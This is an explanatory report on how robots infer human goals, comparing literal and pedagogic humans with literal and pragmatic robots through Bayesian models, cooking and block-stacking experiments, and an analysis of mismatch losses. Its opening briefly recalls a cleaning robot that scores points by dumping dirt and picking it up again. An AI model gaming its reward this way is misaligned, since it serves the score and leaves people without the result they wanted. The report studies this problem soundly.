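# When a robot misjudges whether a person is teaching it: literal and pedagogic humans, literal and pragmatic robots

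## Acting, teaching, and how a robot interprets each

Reward inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they do or say. Engineers turned to it because it is hard to write down exactly what people want. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for picking up dirt can score highest by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues retell this old textbook case in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A robot that instead watches people and computes which goals would explain their behaviour may avoid this problem.

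People act differently when they know that someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook alone works as efficiently as hygiene allows. With a novice watching, the same cook washes their hands at length and in plain view, so that the novice learns to keep raw meat away from other food. A robot in the novice's place has to interpret the hand-washing as either ordinary behaviour or a lesson, and it can choose wrongly. Researchers disagree about whether designers should worry more about a robot missing a lesson or seeing one where there is none.

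### Candidate goals and Bayes' rule

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, higher for what the person wants more. The robot starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a prior P(r), the probability it gives to each candidate r before it has seen anything. Then it observes some behaviour d, such as a demonstration, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(r | d) = P(d | r) P(r) / Σ P(d | r′) P(r′)

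The sum runs over all candidates r′, and the result is the posterior, the robot's new belief. The likelihood, P(d | r), is the probability that the person would do d if they wanted r. It is a model of the person that the designer has to supply. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) criticize theories of learning for mostly treating examples as random draws, when what a learner should conclude from an example depends on how someone chose it.

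Ho and colleagues illustrate the point with whole numbers. Someone has the concept "even numbers" in mind and offers three examples, either 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. If the person draws blindly from the even numbers up to 1,000, putting each one back before the next draw, each sequence has a probability of one in 125 million. But the second is more useful to a learner who starts out thinking "even numbers" and "the number 2" are equally likely, because 2, 18, 202 is impossible under "the number 2" and rules it out. The sequence 2, 2, 2 is certain under "the number 2", so it leaves the learner with odds of 125 million to one in favor of the wrong concept. A good teacher therefore picks examples that both fit the intended concept and rule out the alternative.

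### Noisily rational choice

People do not always take the best option, so the likelihood has to leave room for mistakes. The usual model makes the person noisily rational, which means that better actions have exponentially higher probability:

P(a | r) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(a′))

The sum runs over the available actions a′, and a higher β means the person makes fewer mistakes. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β approaches infinity, the probability of taking a best action approaches 1, split evenly among ties. If one of two actions is better by one point, the person takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. Many authors call this Boltzmann rationality. Some divide by a "temperature" instead of multiplying by β, so a higher temperature means more mistakes. For tasks with several steps, Q replaces r(a), where Q is the total reward the person can still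 expect after taking the action, and the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

*LESS is More* (2020) derives the exponential formula from an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total desirability of all the options. The formula follows if desirability is an exponential function of reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a different justification, based on entropy. Suppose we know only the average amount by which the person falls short of the best possible reward. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this, the noisily rational one has the greatest entropy, so it builds in no further assumption. Its β falls as the shortfall grows.

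One weakness of the model is that it counts near-identical options separately, so if two of three equally good routes are almost the same, those two together get two thirds of the probability. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it is also not the only reasonable model of noisy choice. Marketing researchers, for example, often add random noise to the value of each option and assume the person picks the option with the highest total. Despite these limitations, the model remains standard, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the usual model of the people whose comparisons of outputs are used to train language models.

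### Four players

The ladder of reasoning consists of two humans and two robots, each a probability distribution built on the one before. For example, suppose a person at a workbench picks up one of three parts, labelled 2, 18 and 202, while a robot watches. The robot considers two reward functions, which it initially treats as equally likely. In one, only part 2 is useful, and in the other, all even-numbered parts are equally useful. Let β be so large that the person makes no mistakes.

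A literal human simply pursues the goal, without regard to what an observer will learn. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, write the probability of a demonstration d as

LH(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))

where ∝ means "in proportion to", so that one divides by the total to get probabilities. This is the noisily rational rule with β set to 1. At the workbench, a person who needs part 2 takes it, and a person content with any even part takes each of the three a third of the time.

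A literal robot runs that model backwards with Bayes' rule:

LR(r | d) ∝ LH(d | r) P(r)

The literal robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the oldest form of reward inference from demonstrations. If the person picks up part 2, the likelihood of that choice is 1 under "only part 2" and 1/3 under "any even part", so the robot assigns probability 3/4 to "only part 2". If the person picks up part 18, the robot assigns probability 1 to "any even part".

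A pedagogic human chooses actions partly or wholly for what a literal robot will learn from them. In the version of Shafto and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues apply to demonstrations,

PH(d | r) ∝ LR(r | d)^α

The exponent α sets how hard the person tries to teach. At 0 they pick demonstrations at random, at 1 they pick each in proportion to the belief it would produce in the true reward function, and as α grows they settle on the most convincing one. For example, a person who is content with any even part has three to choose from. Picking up part 2 would leave the literal robot only 1/4 sure of the true reward function, while either of the others would leave it certain. At α = 1, dividing 1/4, 1 and 1 by their total gives the probability of each choice: 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. The person mostly avoids part 2 because it would mislead the robot, even though all three parts serve the job equally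 well.

A pragmatic robot expects exactly that:

PR(r | d) ∝ PH(d | r) P(r)

When the person picks up part 2, the likelihoods are now 1 and 1/9, so the pragmatic robot puts 9/10 on "only part 2", where the literal robot put 3/4. The pragmatic robot is more confident because someone happy with any even part would probably have shown it a different one. The term "pragmatic" comes from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), which compares the robot to a pragmatic listener, who interprets a remark by considering why the speaker chose it. Milli and Dragan call the same machine a "pedagogic robot", although it does no teaching.

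Authors differ more over the pedagogic human. In the formula above this person cares only about the robot's conclusion. For people moving through a grid, Milli and Dragan keep the reward of the task and add a bonus, κ times the rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function; with κ at zero the teaching motive disappears. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, include no bonus. Their pedagogic human values an action by the reward the team can expect once the literal robot has responded to it,

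Q(a; r) = Σ P(b | a) Q*(a, b; r)

where b runs over the literal robot's possible responses and Q* is the value of the two actions together if both players knew the goal from then on. The human then chooses noisily by Q. Such a person informs the robot only as far as informing it pays, which is a different character from a teacher who wants to be understood at any price.

### Counting the levels

The depth of reasoning is the number of times one party's reasoning contains a model of the other's. It is zero for the literal human and three for the pragmatic robot, whose model of the person contains a model of a robot that contains a model of a person. The reasoning can go deeper. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeats the same two steps until teacher and learner stop changing. In the workbench example, the next robot would assign a probability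 of 21/22 to "only part 2", and the one after it 45/46. In the limit, picking up part 2 means only part 2. Fisac and colleagues solve directly for such a fixed point, where the human's choices and the robot's interpretation fit each other.

Game theorists have long used hierarchies of this kind to model players who do not reason all the way to an equilibrium. In one well-known game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players do not think about the others, and their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses 33. In a level-k model, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22, and guesses at higher levels get closer to zero.

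Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed instead that each player expects a mixture of players from all the lower steps. They estimate that players in many games average about 1.5 steps. A two-step player who assumes that average expects 40% of the others to be at step zero and 60% at step one. The player therefore expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 27. *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning* (2023) describes the contrast in terms of best responses, meaning the policies that earn the most against a given policy of the other player. The level-k player best-responds to the level just below, while the cognitive-hierarchy player best-responds to all the lower levels at once.

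The literal and pragmatic robots belong to the level-k family, since each assumes the person is exactly one level below it. A robot that gave some probability to both the literal and the pedagogic human would use a mixture model, which is closer to a cognitive hierarchy. The literal human is at the lowest level here, but unlike the lowest-level players in the number game, who guess at random, the literal human pursues a goal competently.

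Authors also number the rungs in ways that collide:

| Player | Milli and Dragan | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | H0 | H0 |
| Literal robot | R0 | R1 |
| Pedagogic human | H1 | H2 |
| Pragmatic robot | R1 | R3 |

Milli and Dragan number the humans and robots by moving to a new number at each human, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac move to a new number at each player, human or robot. "R1" is therefore the pragmatic robot in Milli and Dragan's paper but the literal robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's, so this report uses the names "literal" and "pragmatic" instead of numbers.

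### Why a shared payoff makes a person teach

The usual explanation for why a person would teach a robot is a model called the assistance game. At the start, a reward function is drawn at random from a distribution that both the human and the robot know, but only the human learns which function was drawn. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward. The robot has to infer the reward function from the human's actions.

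Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the game as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) also traces the idea to 2014 work by Fern and others, but that earlier model treated the human as part of the environment, so it could not represent a human who decides to teach. The core of the definition is unchanged in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), where an informed player and an uninformed one share a reward.

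An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrates this incentive. A person can make two office items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to this person and a staple 0.51. A literal human makes two staples, worth 1.02. A literal robot infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then infers that the person values the two almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is about 4 more.

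Teaching isn't one of the person's goals in this example, but the person has a reason to teach because the robot's later work counts towards the same total. The example also proves that a literal human need not be the best response to a literal robot, even though a literal robot is the best response to a literal human. A designer who builds a robot on the assumption that people ignore it therefore gives them a reason to take it into account. Milli and Dragan also allow a second version of the game in which the payoff is the accuracy of the robot's inference, which gives the person a direct reason to teach.

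However, a person with an incentive to teach may not know that the robot is learning, may be in a hurry, or may teach badly. Experiments find that people change what they do when they know a learner will watch, but a robot on the job still has to make an assumption about whether the person is teaching.

### Two ways to be wrong

A mismatch occurs when the robot's assumption about the human's depth of reasoning is false. A pragmatic robot infers too much from a literal human's choice, because it assumes the choice was meant to teach it something. Suppose the literal human at the workbench picks up part 2. There is a one in four chance that this person would have been happy with any even part and happened to reach for that one. The pragmatic robot puts the chance at only one in ten, because it counts the parts left on the bench as evidence.

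When a literal robot is paired with a pedagogic human, it draws too weak an inference because it mistakes a deliberate signal for an ordinary choice. After the person picks up part 2, the robot's confidence should be 9/10, but it is only 3/4. If the person picks up part 18, the literal and pragmatic robots reach the same correct conclusion, so the mismatch does no harm. In this example, the mismatch matters only when the person's choice is consistent with both reward functions.

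The two errors have different consequences, even though they look symmetric. Milli and Dragan proved that, under mild assumptions, a pragmatic robot with a literal human never earns more reward than a literal robot with a pedagogic human.

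## Cooking and block stacking: what is gained when human and robot match

Engineers accept the risk of a pragmatic robot because it can learn more from each action if the person really is teaching. The person has reason to teach because an expert demonstration is not always the best one for a learner. In the office-supplies example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the values of a paperclip and a staple add up to 1. If the person makes two staples and the robot then makes 90, the total is worth 92 times the value of a staple. If the person makes one of each and the robot then makes 50 of each, the total is worth 51 whatever the person prefers. One of each is therefore the better demonstration whenever a staple is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, but an expert makes one of each only when a staple is worth exactly 0.5.

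Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the highest reward was. The instructive demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward to wrong estimates after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones.

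The robot on the grid was literal, so all of the improvement came from the human. This is also true in the office supplies task, because a pragmatic robot would respond to each possible demonstration exactly as a literal one does. A pragmatic robot can only do better in tasks where it matters what the person could have done but didn't.

### Leaving out the spinach

Fisac and colleagues built such a task in a simulated kitchen, where a person and a robot prepare a meal from spinach, tomatoes and bread. Only the person knows whether the meal should be soup or salad, and they cannot or will not tell the robot. The team earns a reward only for the intended dish. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, with no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast, so the person cannot finish either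 dish alone.

Suppose the person wants soup but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot fails to learn the recipe from this and does not go on to make soup. It assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew the goal, and such a person might well leave the spinach to the robot. A pragmatic robot expects anyone who wanted salad to add the spinach, so it takes the waiting as a sign of soup and goes on to make it.

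As an invented example, suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the person wants salad rather than soup, and that a person who wants soup always waits at this point. The robot then sees the person wait. If it thinks a person who wants salad would wait half the time, the probability of soup rises from 20% to 33% by Bayes' rule, and the robot carries on with the salad. If it thinks such a person would wait only one time in ten, the probability of soup rises to 71%.

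Fisac and colleagues do not choose these probabilities by hand. They compute the person's behavior and the robot's interpretation together. Let s be the state of the kitchen, B the robot's current belief, b the robot's action, which the person sees first, and a the person's action. The person is noisily rational:

P(a | r) ∝ exp(β Q(s, B, a, b; r))

With that as the likelihood, Bayes' rule gives the robot's new belief, B′. Q is the total reward the team can expect, which a Bellman recursion defines. This is an equation that gives the value of acting now in terms of the value of the situation that follows:

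Q(s, B, a, b; r) = r(s, a, b) + γ E[Q(s′, B′, a′, b′; r)]

Here γ discounts later rewards, and E averages over what may happen next. The robot's next action b′ is the best one given its new belief, and the person's next action a′ is again a noisy choice.

These equations are circular. Q depends on what the robot will believe next, the robot's belief depends on how it thinks the person chooses, and the person chooses by Q. Fisac and colleagues solve them by working backwards from the end of the task. On the last turn, only the immediate reward counts, because no further work remains for the robot. For the turn before, they use the last turn's values to find a way for the person to choose actions and a way for the robot to interpret them that are consistent with each other. They repeat this step back to the first turn.

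With four recipes, and a robot that started out with no idea which one the person wanted, the pairs made the right dish this often:

| Human's mistakes | Literal human, literal robot | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Very frequent (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Frequent (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Occasional (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| None | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is small when the person acts almost at random, because there is little teaching to interpret. At β = 2.5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot do about as well as a literal pair whose human never errs. However, both columns show matched pairs, so the human and the robot both change between columns, and we can't tell from the table how much of the gain is due to the robot.

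### The human's share and the robot's share

Earlier methods for solving such games considered every way of assigning a human action to each recipe, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of recipes. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the person knows the recipe to compute the person's choice directly, so they only had to search over the robot's actions. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. This kind of planning is still too slow for a robot to do while it works, except in special cases such as the one-round tasks of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac.

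In Malik and colleagues' cooking example, the ingredients are meat, bread and tomatoes, and the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The robot prepares meat first. A literal human picks at random among the ingredients the recipe allows, which often leaves the robot unsure which dish the person wants. A pedagogic human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, because the sandwich doesn't contain them. A pedagogic human who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Preparing bread would be useful, but it might confuse the robot because both dishes contain bread.

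Waiting therefore means "sandwich" in this kitchen, whereas it meant "soup" in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen. What an action signals depends on what else the person could have done, and it can also depend on convention. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or red button to ask for a blue or red object. Pressing blue for blue is the natural convention, but pressing blue for red would work equally well if both sides expected it. So a person and a robot can reason to the same depth and still misunderstand each other if they assume different conventions. Fisac and colleagues expect people to converge on the more obvious convention, but their model does not explain how.

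Malik and colleagues also crossed the human's actual behavior with the robot's assumption, using three ingredients and four recipes. This is how often each pair made the right dish when the robot was correct about whether the person makes mistakes:

| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, no mistakes | 70% | 74% |
| Pedagogic, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Literal, noisy | 48% | 41% |
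| Pedagogic, noisy | 75% | 97% |

The human's behavior matters far more than the robot's assumption. When nobody makes mistakes, a teaching human raises success to 100% with either the literal or the pragmatic robot. With a noisy teacher, the literal robot succeeds 75% of the time and the pragmatic robot 97%. Much of that gap must come from how the literal robot allows for mistakes, not from its failure to expect a lesson, because a literal robot that wrongly expected no mistakes also reached 97% with the same teacher.

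Of the two mismatched pairs, a literal robot with a pedagogic human succeeds more often than a pragmatic robot with a literal human, as Milli and Dragan's theorem predicts. The success rates are 100% and 74% without mistakes, and 75% and 41% with them.

### Three blocks and 35 goals

In the cooking tasks, researchers had to write down a model of the human and solve for the robot's best policy, its rule for choosing actions. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) instead used reinforcement learning to train both a teacher and a learner, each a simulated robot arm. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and repeats those that earn reward.

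Their opening example has three blocks on a table, with green and red close together and blue further away. The teacher wants to show the goal "blue next to green". A naive teacher may push the blue block over to the green one, but this also puts blue near red, so the learner cannot tell which of the two mattered. A pedagogical teacher moves the green block to the blue one, away from red, which leaves only one interpretation.

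In the full task, a goal specifies which blocks are close together and which block is on top of which. There are 35 physically possible arrangements, including stacks and pyramids. The naive teacher practiced until it could reach them all. The pedagogical teacher could also earn one extra point each time it reached a goal. It applied Bayes' rule to its own movements, using its own policy as the likelihood, to infer which goal they suggested, and it earned the point if that was the goal it had pursued. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues then tested both teachers in situations where a single movement can satisfy two different goals. The naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time and the pedagogical teacher's 9% of the time.

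The learner watched a demonstration and inferred the goal, and the teacher told it whether it was right. It added the demonstrations it had interpreted correctly to its training data, then practiced the goal it had inferred. A literal learner did only this. A pragmatic learner also earned an extra point whenever its movements revealed its goal, as the pedagogical teacher had. The results below, for 100 and 1,000 demonstrations per goal, are averages over five training runs. "Inferred" is the share of demonstrations whose goal the learner identified, and "reached" is its success rate when given a goal to carry out.

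| Teacher and learner | Inferred (100) | Reached (100) | Inferred (1,000) | Reached (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

The pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner, the pair with both extra rewards, did best throughout, and their lead was largest when demonstrations were scarce. Both pairs with only one of the rewards also did better than the pair with neither. With 100 demonstrations, the pragmatic learner with a naive teacher did much better than the literal learner with a pedagogical teacher. With 1,000, it did worse at inferring goals, and the pragmatic reward raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

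"Pragmatic" has a different meaning in this study, so the results don't show that a robot that assumes it is being taught is safe with a person who isn't teaching, or better than a literal robot. The pragmatic robot of Fisac and colleagues assumes that the person is choosing actions with the robot's inferences in mind. The pragmatic learner of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues does not make this assumption. It interprets a demonstration by working out which goal would have led it to move that way itself, and the extra reward trains it to move in ways that make its own goals easy to infer. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues distinguish this from detecting whether a teacher is pedagogical, and they note that neither program had a model of the other. The study shows that clearer demonstrations and better-trained learners both help. It does not measure the harm from a mismatch, because a learner that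 never assumes its partner is teaching cannot be wrong about that when paired with a naive teacher.

### Humans made to fit the robot

Nearly all of these gains come from simulated humans whose design suits the robot. The instructive human on the grid planned its path around the robot's learning algorithm. In the kitchen task of Fisac and colleagues, the robot has an exactly correct model of the person, who is assumed to know the robot's current beliefs and whose errors are modeled as random noise. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), call it unrealistic to assume that the person knows the robot's beliefs. Their human estimates those beliefs from the robot's past actions, but this human is also simulated and follows the noisily rational rule. The block-stacking teacher and learner had the same network design and set of possible goals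 and movements.

Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study in which twelve participants, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with a pragmatic and a literal robot on a screen. Across all tasks, the pragmatic robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes, but about equal with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred the pragmatic robot. The experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that did not, but many reported behaving much the same way with both. One described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible. If participants were teaching both robots, the pilot cannot show how well a pragmatic robot works with someone who is not teaching.

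Another approach is to fit the model of the human to data. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in the video game Minecraft, sometimes alone and sometimes with a human helper. Models of a reward-maximizing player predicted these people's actions poorly and built much faster than they did, so the researchers trained their assistant with a model that combined planning with imitation of the recordings. In a test with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of building actions they needed. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper. The researchers did not have to decide in advance whether people teach, because the assistant could learn from whatever teaching the recordings contained.

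The pragmatic robot that Fisac and colleagues describe depends on judging correctly whether a person is teaching it, and Milli and Dragan found that its advantage over a literal robot can vanish with real people.

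## Walking on the grass: why one mismatch costs more than the other

A robot is about to cross a park. It knows that the pavement is always fine to walk on but doesn't know whether the grass is, and it watches one person cross first. Milli and Dragan use this example to show how the literal and pragmatic robots make opposite mistakes.

If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal human has no preference between grass and pavement and is equally likely to take either. A pedagogic human always takes the grass, because only that shows the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both humans keep to the pavement. Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or off limits.

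When the person walks on the grass, both robots conclude that it is fine, since neither kind of human would walk there otherwise. The robots disagree only when the person takes the pavement. A literal robot expects to see this every time if the grass is off limits and half the time if it is fine. By Bayes' rule,

P(off limits | pavement) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

A pragmatic robot expects people to walk on the grass whenever they are allowed to, so when it sees someone on the pavement, it becomes certain that the grass is off limits.

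### What each pair loses

Milli and Dragan do not quantify the harm in this example, so the losses here are this report's own calculations. The robot's loss is (1 − p)², where p is the probability it gives to the truth. This ranges from 0 when the robot is certain and right to 1 when it is certain and wrong.

A pragmatic robot with a pedagogic human is always certain and always right, so its loss is 0.

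A literal robot with a pedagogic human also loses nothing when the grass is fine, because the person walks on it. When the grass is off limits, the robot gives the truth a probability of 2/3 and loses (1/3)² = 1/9. Each case comes up half the time:

1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18

With a literal human, there is a 1/4 chance that the grass is fine and the person walks on it, and a 1/4 chance that it is fine but the person takes the pavement anyway. Half the time, the grass is off limits. The literal robot gives the truth probabilities of 1, 1/3 and 2/3 in these cases, so its average loss is

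1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 4/9 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/6

The pragmatic robot is certain in all three cases, but wrong when the person takes the pavement past a lawn they could have used:

1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4

A robot that ignored the person and stayed at 50% would also lose 1/4, so by this measure a pragmatic robot learns nothing useful on balance from a literal human.

| Robot and human | Loss if grass is fine | Loss if off limits | Average |
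|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic, pedagogic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Literal, pedagogic | 0 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| Literal, literal | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Pragmatic, literal | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The pragmatic robot is too cautious here. It stays off grass that it was free to use, but it is never wrong about grass that is off limits. The literal robot always gives forbidden grass a one in three chance of being allowed. When Milli and Dragan suggest that a literal robot may be "safer", they mean that it loses less when the designer is wrong about the human, not that it is less likely to walk on forbidden grass.

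### Why the loss has to reward honest probabilities

We could more simply score the robot by the probability it gives to the truth, without squaring it. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) uses a similar measure for a teacher and a learner. Its success rate is the average probability that the learner gives to the truth as the number of teaching rounds grows without limit.

On the lawn, with a pedagogic human, the pragmatic robot would score 1 on this measure and the literal robot 5/6. With a literal human, the pragmatic robot would score 3/4 and the literal robot 2/3. The last two scores are now in the wrong order, because the pragmatic robot outscores the literal robot even though only the literal robot models this human correctly.

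The reason is that the simpler score rewards exaggeration. After a literal human takes the pavement, the grass is off limits two times out of three. If the robot reports a probability p that it is off limits, its expected score is

2/3 × p + 1/3 × (1 − p) = 1/3 + p/3

This keeps rising until p = 1. An honest report of 2/3 scores 5/9, while a false claim of certainty scores 2/3. The pragmatic robot makes exactly that claim, for reasons of its own, and collects the bonus. The literal robot reports what it believes and so is no longer the best response to a literal human. With the squared loss, the expected loss is

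2/3 × (1 − p)² + 1/3 × p²

and this is lowest at p = 2/3. Honesty now costs 2/9 and feigned certainty 1/3.

Statisticians who evaluate weather forecasts have studied this problem. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than their true belief, and strictly proper if doing so always makes it worse. The squared score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is strictly proper. The logarithm of the probability given to the truth is also strictly proper, but the probability itself is not proper.

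An improper score can often be repaired by scoring each forecaster as if they had made the report they expect to score best. In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) apply this to yes-or-no forecasts where the score is the probability given to the true outcome. The best report is always 0 or 1, whichever is closer to the forecaster's belief, so the repaired score counts how often the answer they think more likely is right.

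Milli and Dragan measure accuracy with this count. Their robot names the reward function it finds most probable, and its score is how often it is correct. The count is proper, so their ranking holds for it, but it isn't strictly proper, and it doesn't distinguish the two robots in the lawn example. Both answer "off limits" after seeing the pavement and "fine" after seeing the grass, so both are right every time with a pedagogic human and 75% of the time with a literal one.

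### Three inequalities

The order of the four losses holds beyond the lawn example. Let U(H, R) be the average shared payoff, measured in reward or accuracy, when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. As before, LH and PH are the literal and pedagogic humans, and LR and PR are the literal and pragmatic robots.

Milli and Dragan assume that each robot is a best response to the human it expects, so no other robot gets a higher reward with that human.

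They ask less of the human. A best response would require a person to find the single most effective demonstration every time, which they consider unrealistic. Their pedagogic human only has to make an improving response, which means doing at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does:

U(PH, LR) ≥ U(LH, LR)

A person may therefore teach clumsily or irrationally, as long as the pair ends up no worse off than if the person had not tried to teach. On the lawn, the pedagogic human easily meets this condition, because teaching cuts the literal robot's loss from 1/6 to 1/18.

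The ranking is

U(PH, PR) ≥ U(PH, LR) ≥ U(LH, LR) ≥ U(LH, PR)

and the proof changes one player at a time. Start with the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot. Replacing the robot with a literal one cannot raise the payoff, because PR is a best response to PH. Replacing the human with a literal one cannot raise it either, because PH is an improving response to LR. Finally, putting the pragmatic robot back cannot raise it, because LR is a best response to LH.

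The mismatched pairs rank second and last, so a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The same argument applies at higher levels of reasoning, for any level of human and robot and the level directly above it.

The proof shows that the result has little to do with pragmatic robots. Comparing the two mismatched pairs takes only the last two inequalities, which would hold with any other robot in place of PR. For example, a robot that entirely ignored the literal human it was paired with could not do better than a literal robot paired with a pedagogic human.

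The comparison also changes the human and the robot at once. A pedagogic human is easier to interpret, so part of the literal robot's apparent advantage comes from the human. Gneiting and Raftery warn about a similar problem in weather forecasting, where scores from different places or seasons partly reflect how predictable the weather was. On the lawn, the two mismatched pairs differ by 1/4 − 1/18 = 7/36. Replacing the literal human with a pedagogic one, while keeping the robot literal, accounts for 4/36. The choice of robot accounts for the other 3/36.

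Designers choose the robot but not the human, so they need to know how much loss the wrong robot adds with each kind of human. Choosing the pragmatic robot for a literal human adds 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 to the loss, while choosing the literal robot for a pedagogic human adds 1/18. In this example, wrongly assuming that the human is teaching therefore adds one and a half times as much loss as failing to recognize that they are.

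However, the ranking does not guarantee this. In Malik and colleagues' cooking simulations with people who make mistakes, the four success rates followed the ranking, but missing a lesson lowered the success rate by 22 percentage points, while wrongly expecting one lowered it by only 7.

### The worst case

The ranking is enough to favor the literal robot if the designer wants to limit the worst outcome and knows only that each person is either literal or pedagogic. Both robots do worst with the literal human, and the literal robot does at least as well with that human as the pragmatic robot does. In the lawn example, the worst average loss is 1/6 for the literal robot and 1/4 for the pragmatic robot.

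It follows that no robot has a better worst case than the literal robot, though Milli and Dragan do not draw this stronger conclusion. Any robot may meet a literal human, and none does better with that human than the literal robot does. A robot that hedged between the two kinds of human could improve the average but not the worst case.

Decision theorists call a choice of this kind a robust Bayes act, meaning the one whose expected loss is smallest in the worst case over a set of probability distributions. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that, under certain regularity conditions, the main step in finding it is to maximize a generalized form of entropy. Here that means looking for the population of humans that leaves even a perfectly informed designer with the highest loss. If a share s of people are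 pedagogic and the robot knows s, the lowest loss it can achieve on the lawn is

(1 − s) / (2(3 − s))

This falls from 1/6 when nobody teaches to 0 when everybody does. The hardest population is the one without teachers, and the literal robot is the best response to it.

### How many people have to be teaching

A designer who cares about the average needs to know how common teaching is. With a share s of pedagogic humans on the lawn, the average losses are

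literal robot: s/18 + (1 − s)/6

pragmatic robot: (1 − s)/4

The two robots lose the same amount, 1/10, when s = 3/5. A robot that gave the two kinds of human their correct probabilities would lose 1/12 at that point. If half of all people teach, the literal robot loses 1/9 and the pragmatic robot 1/8. If 80% teach, the literal robot loses 0.078 and the pragmatic robot 0.05. So in this example, a designer with no idea whether people are teaching has a weak reason to build the literal robot, but one who has seen most people teach should build the pragmatic one.

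In general, let C be what the pragmatic robot costs with a literal human, U(LH, LR) − U(LH, PR), and let G be what it gains with a pedagogic human, U(PH, PR) − U(PH, LR). The pragmatic robot is better on average when sG is greater than (1 − s)C, so the break-even share is

s* = C / (C + G)

On the lawn, C is 1/12 and G is 1/18, so the break-even share is again 3/5. In the cooking simulations with mistakes, the formula gives 7/(7 + 22), so the pragmatic robot does better overall once more than about 24% of people teach. Neither the formula nor these shares appear in Milli and Dragan's paper. Their ranking implies that C and G are never negative, but it doesn't limit their ratio, so the break-even share can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

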